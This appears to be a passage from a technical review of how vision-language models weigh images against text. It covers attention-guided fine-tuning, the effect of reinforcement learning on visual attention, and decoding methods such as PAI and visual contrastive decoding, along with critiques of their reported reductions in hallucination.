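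Sinha and colleagues also covered the part of the picture needed for the answer in 500 examples that all the compared models had answered correctly. On CLEVR, this lowered confidence in the right answer by 28 points for the model with ordinary fine-tuning and by 60 for the one with attention-guided fine-tuning. On ChartQA, the drops were 16 and 44 points. This is good evidence that attention-guided fine-tuning makes a model rely more on the image than ordinary fine-tuning does. Covering an irrelevant area of the same size would show whether the model depends on the right part of the picture or has just become more sensitive to any damage.

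The size of a change in attention is still a poor guide to the change in reliance on the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on CLEVR, the ratio of visual attention during the answer to visual attention during the reasoning fell from 0.386 to 0.230, a large shift in visual attention towards the reasoning, but visual dependence rose only from 0.41 to 0.43.

### More attention after reinforcement learning

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines three published recipes that first train a model on worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In all three, reinforcement learning increased attention from reasoning tokens to visual tokens, mainly in the middle and late layers, although it did not reward attention directly.

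To test whether the models also used the image more, the researchers counted questions a model answered correctly with the real image but incorrectly with a black one. A separate score counts questions it answered correctly both with the image and with a written description in its place. The table shows how these scores, and accuracy on text-only mathematics, changed during reinforcement learning.

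| Recipe | Right with image, wrong with black image | Right with image and with description | Text-only mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47% → 42% | 55% → 61% | 78% → 78% |
| MMR1 | 44% → 50% | 46% → 54% | 60% → 62% |
| Revisual | 40% → 35% | 56% → 59% | 81% → 88% |

Attention to the image rose under every training recipe, but the score meant to measure reliance on the image rose under only one.

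They don't show that reliance fell under the other two recipes, because the first score also drops when a model gets better at guessing without the image. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the image and 33 of those with a black image, for a score of 47. If training raises these numbers to 84 and 42, the score falls to 42, even though the model answers more questions correctly with the image. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests that the tests may have had only about 100 questions. If so, changes of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

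The score with written descriptions improved under all three recipes, which Li and colleagues interpret as better alignment between vision and reasoning. But correct answers based only on a question's wording would also count toward this score, so it can rise without the model using the image more.

The researchers also copied the middle and late layers from each model after reinforcement learning into its earlier version. This raised the description score by three to five points. The black-image score fell by five points for OpenMMReasoner and seven for MMR1, and rose by two for Revisual. Copying the layers where attention to the image had increased therefore transferred some of the gain in reasoning, but did not consistently increase reliance on the image.

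## What happens when the image's weight is raised during generation?

Training sets how a VLM combines image and text, but whoever runs the model can still shift the balance during generation. One method multiplies attention to the visual tokens inside the network, and another adjusts the network's output probabilities. Both methods use a multiplier that acts as a fusion weight set by hand. Most of this research aims to stop models from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture, so the usual tests are photo captioning and POPE's yes-or-no questions.

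### Multiplying attention

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, introduced a method called PAI. It works on the raw attention scores, before the softmax function turns them into weights. At each step, every visual token's score becomes

score + α · |score|.

With α = 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 3, which multiplies the token's weight relative to the text by e, or about 2.7. The absolute value makes negative scores rise too, so −2 becomes −1. Liu and colleagues say that attention heads that attend little to the image get a smaller increase, but this is true only of positive scores. A score of −4 rises to −2, which multiplies the relative weight by 7.4, so patches that had almost no weight can get the largest proportional increase.

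The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 describing 500 photographs with greedy decoding. F1 here covers the objects mentioned.

| α | Captions with an invented object | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 46.2% | 75.9 |
| 0.2 | 47.4% | 76.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 62.6 |

At a setting of 0.7, the output was so unbalanced that the researchers stopped the test. The useful range is narrow and differs between models. The researchers chose 0.5 for LLaVA and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 visual tokens.

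Some of the improvement comes from LLaVA naming fewer objects. If precision is one minus the share of mentioned objects that are invented, these figures imply that LLaVA named about 68% of the real objects before the change, roughly 62% at α = 0.5 and 47% at 0.6. However, GPT-4V rated 50 of LLaVA's PAI captions as slightly more detailed than the originals.

PAI also subtracts a little of the distribution the model produces without the image, but this seems to matter less in LLaVA. Increasing the subtraction tenfold left the share of captions with invented objects at 23–25%.

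Other researchers describe side effects. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that PAI makes models repeat themselves, such as by mentioning the same boats in consecutive sentences. *PAINT* (2025) argues that boosting all visual tokens equally can amplify noise. According to *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025), models also hallucinate when they attend too much to the image.

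### More attention to the same places

*Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (Gong, Zheng et al., 2026) applied PAI's amplification to LLaVA-1.5 and tested it on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, and Reefknot, which asks how objects are related. These are different abilities, since a model can recognize a man, a cake and some candles without knowing whether the man is blowing the candles out. As amplification increased, F1 on POPE rose steadily, by 3.1 points in all. The Reefknot score improved slightly under mild amplification, then fell back to about where it started.

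They suspect that attention gets stuck. In 500 incorrect descriptions of relations, the pattern of attention over the image changed less from word to word than in 500 correct ones. Their measure numbers the patches row by row, so on LLaVA's 24-by-24 grid, moving one patch down counts as much as moving 24 patches across. The descriptions also came from ordinary decoding, so they don't show how attention moves once amplified.

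PAI's formula suggests that amplification would not shift attention away from the image patches that already dominate. If two patches have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets 7.4 times the weight of the second. With α = 0.5, the scores become 6 and 3, and the ratio grows to 20.

A more direct test mixed each step's attention with that of the step before. At full strength, this lowered the Reefknot score from 64.4 to 47.7. A control that spread attention just as widely, but without using the previous step, lowered it only to 55.9. This shows that holding attention in place does harm, but not how many ordinary errors it causes. The proposed remedy strengthens patches that are gaining attention and weakens those that have dominated for a while. It raised the score to 67.2, compared with 64.7 for PAI.

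### Reweighting the probabilities

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice at each step, with the image and without it, and scores each possible next token by

score = (1 + α) log p(with image) − α log p(no image).

The score equals the token's ordinary log-probability plus α times its log ratio. With α = 1, the exponential of the score is the square of the token's probability with the image, divided by its probability without the image. The table applies this formula to the green banana example and adds a stray word from the "others".

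| Next token | Without the image | With the image | Exponential of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| "green" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| stray word | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 4.0 |

"Green" now scores higher than "yellow", so the written answer could change. But the stray word scores higher than both, because its probability without the image was tiny. Most of these methods therefore have a cut-off rule. A common version drops any token whose probability with the image is less than a tenth of the top token's. Here the limit is 0.055, which removes the stray word and keeps "green".

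In log-odds, the rule multiplies the image's evidence by 1 + α and leaves the language prior unchanged. The prior against "green" was −2.89, and the image shifted it by 2.57. Setting α = 1 doubles that shift and gives −2.89 + 5.14, or 2.25 in favour of "green". This halves the image evidence needed to overturn the prior. In this example, any α above about 0.12 is enough to favour "green".

Doubling the image's weight is a mistake if the model had already weighed it correctly. Suppose yellow bananas are 18 times as common as green ones, and a blurry photograph fits a green banana five times as well as a yellow one. "Yellow" is still the better guess. Setting α = 1 squares the factor of five to 25, which exceeds 18, so the model answers "green".

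### Three versions of the comparison

*VLIS* (Chung and Yu, 2023) uses the image's effect on a VLM to steer a separate text-only language model. It multiplies each token's probability in the text-only model by the ratio of the token's probabilities in the VLM with and without the image. The probability without the image is an average of the results for a black image and a white one. If the text-only model assigned the same probabilities as the VLM without its image, the two would cancel, leaving the VLM's ordinary probabilities. VLIS therefore increases the image's influence only where the text-only model has a weaker prior than the VLM without its image, or where the user flattens the text-only model's probabilities.

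VLIS is partly meant to stop irrelevant pictures from misleading VLMs. It raised BLIP-2's score from 31.7 to 34.2 on OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, but hardly changed it on VQA v2. Generating each token takes three runs of the VLM and one of the text model. The cut-off also depends on the text model, so VLIS drops a word to which that model assigns a very low probability, even if the picture plainly shows what the word describes.

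*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which uses a noisy copy of the picture for the second run. In an example with a black banana, "black" becomes less probable as the noise increases, while "yellow" and "green" become more probable, so Leng and colleagues treat the noisy run as a stand-in for the prior. VCD raised accuracy on POPE by up to 5.8 percentage points compared with sampling.

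Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, removed the image altogether. Their method, M3ID, is meant to counter the image's declining effect over long answers, so its α grows with the position t:

α = e^(λt) − 1.

With λ = 0.02, α is 0.22 at the tenth token, 1.7 at the fiftieth and 6.4 at the hundredth. M3ID applies the correction only when the model is unsure, which in the best setting meant when no token had a probability above 0.3. It would still call the green banana "yellow", because that answer has a probability of 0.55 before any correction.

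In captions by a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, while the share of real objects mentioned dropped from 55.2% to 54.0%. With a stronger correction (λ = 0.1 rather than 0.02), the 7-billion-parameter version mentioned only 45.5% of the real objects, down from 55.0%, and a larger share of the objects it mentioned were invented. Favero and colleagues explain that the method can leave out things the prior predicted correctly. Given a picture of a man with a dog on a leash, the model might describe the dog and omit the man, because the leash already makes a person likely.

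### Did the image do it?

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that contrastive decoding's success on POPE has almost nothing to do with the image. Half of POPE's correct answers are "yes", but with greedy decoding LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to only 39.2% of the questions about everyday photographs in one part of the test. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set, where the model already said "yes" too often, VCD made it say "yes" even more often, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Models tend to answer "no" when the picture is noisy, so subtracting the noisy picture's output scores favours "yes".

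They then built sham methods that don't use the image's effect. One of these changed every answer that was nearly tied between "yes" and "no" to "yes", which raised accuracy on the first set to 89.6%, higher than with VCD.

Yin and colleagues also criticize the cut-off. In one example, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven, but the cut-off removes "yes" and guarantees the right one. This makes sampling close to greedy decoding, which is more accurate on such questions anyway. Applied without contrast, the cut-off improved accuracy on another part of POPE by 1.2 to 1.6 points. By their figures, that is about 70% of VCD's average gain across three models, though they say it accounts for nearly all the gain from contrastive decoding.

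Yin and colleagues also tested captions. With greedy decoding, VCD raised the share that contained an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the caption tests to newer models. The table shows the share of captions with at least one invented object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
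|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD and its cut-off | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

VCD did worse than its cut-off alone in all three models. When the researchers replaced VCD's adjustments in LLaVA with random numbers of similar size, the figure fell to 51.4%. On POPE, adding one constant to every question's log-odds raised LLaVA's accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, higher than with any of the three contrastive methods they tried.

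VCD also pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes", by about as much as it pushed the correct ones. This is strong evidence against VCD as a fix for invented objects, though the analysis leaves out wrong "no" answers, which VCD might correct more selectively.

Bendre and colleagues also make a weaker argument, based on how often contrast raises the scores of invented objects in captions. Adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. With VCD, invented objects in LLaVA's captions gained more than real ones (0.45 compared with 0.21). With SID, which uses only the least informative visual tokens in the second run, real objects gained more (0.85 compared with 0.27).

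### Removing the image instead of adding noise

Some of these objections don't apply to Shin's tests, which compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding on the same questions. The cut-off can't improve greedy decoding, because it never removes the top token. On the hardest part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones shown, contrasting the model's predictions with those it makes without the image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.6% to 84.5%. It corrected 38 answers and made 16 correct ones wrong. It changed 22 answers from "no" to "yes" and 32 from "yes" to "no", so it did not generally push answers towards "yes". Contrasting with a noisy image lowered accuracy to 80.7%, and three-quarters of the answers it changed went from "no" to "yes".

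The gain is small and doesn't extend to every model and task. In LLaVA-NeXT, all 69 changed answers went from "no" to "yes", and Shin does not count that model's higher accuracy as a reduction in hallucination. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 25.7% to 28.2%. The captions also shrank from 84 words to 70 and took 70% longer to produce.

Shin also tried correcting only content words whose probability the image had lowered. This gave the same yes-or-no answers on all 7,200 test questions and altered at least 70% fewer responses. Captions returned to 81 words, but 27.7% of the objects in them were still invented.

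The effect is small partly because contrast changes the top word only if a competitor's log ratio exceeds the top word's by more than the gap between their log-probabilities divided by α. If the model ignores the image completely, its probabilities are the same with and without it, so every log ratio is zero and contrastive decoding has no effect at any α.

A related decoder, SAFE, from Zhao and colleagues, penalizes words with low log ratios and had similarly uneven results. It scored 3.55 on MMHal-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, where the next best method scored 1.69, but the test has only 96 questions and one GPT-based judge. SAFE also shortened LLaVA's captions, which contained 16.0 invented tokens per 100, compared with 16.2 for ordinary beam search decoding. On MMMU's science questions, where prior knowledge matters, its accuracy was 23.3%, compared with 32.0% for sampling. SAFE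 needs about twice as much computation as comparable methods.

### What more weight cannot add

If a vision encoder produces identical visual tokens for a dog with four legs and a dog with five, the language model receives the same input and gives the same probabilities for both. Scaling attention or subtracting the no-image distribution can't distinguish the two dogs, whatever the value of α. If the encoder gets a colour wrong, a larger weight increases the wrong colour's influence on the text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PAI is limited by the trained model's abilities.

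Giving the image more weight can help when the visual information is present but underused. For example, amplifying the attention heads that favour the image corrected 12–33% of the answers in which the model's prior had overridden the visual information.

Correcting the model's predictions by contrasting them with those it makes without the image doesn't improve perception. For a one-word answer, the no-image distribution is the same whichever picture accompanies the question. If one photograph supports "green" over "yellow" more than another does, the correction preserves that order. It changes only how much support "green" needs to win. That can improve the answers if the model had been giving its prior too much weight, but a higher score alone doesn't show that this was the reason.

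A fair test would use the same decoding rule for the method and the baseline, and would also test the cut-off alone. On yes-or-no questions, researchers should report how many answers the method corrects and how many it spoils, counting changes from yes to no separately from changes from no to yes. They should also compare the method with a constant shift toward yes or no, chosen on separate questions. For captions, the comparison should keep the number of real objects mentioned roughly equal, since a model can avoid inventing objects by naming fewer objects overall.

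It also helps to test with different images. If each question comes with two images that have different answers, the prior is wrong for at least one of them, and a method that merely opposes the prior will tend to make one answer wrong as it corrects the other. Editing the relevant object is another check. If raising the image's weight makes a model call a green banana green, recolouring the banana yellow should change the answer back to "yellow".
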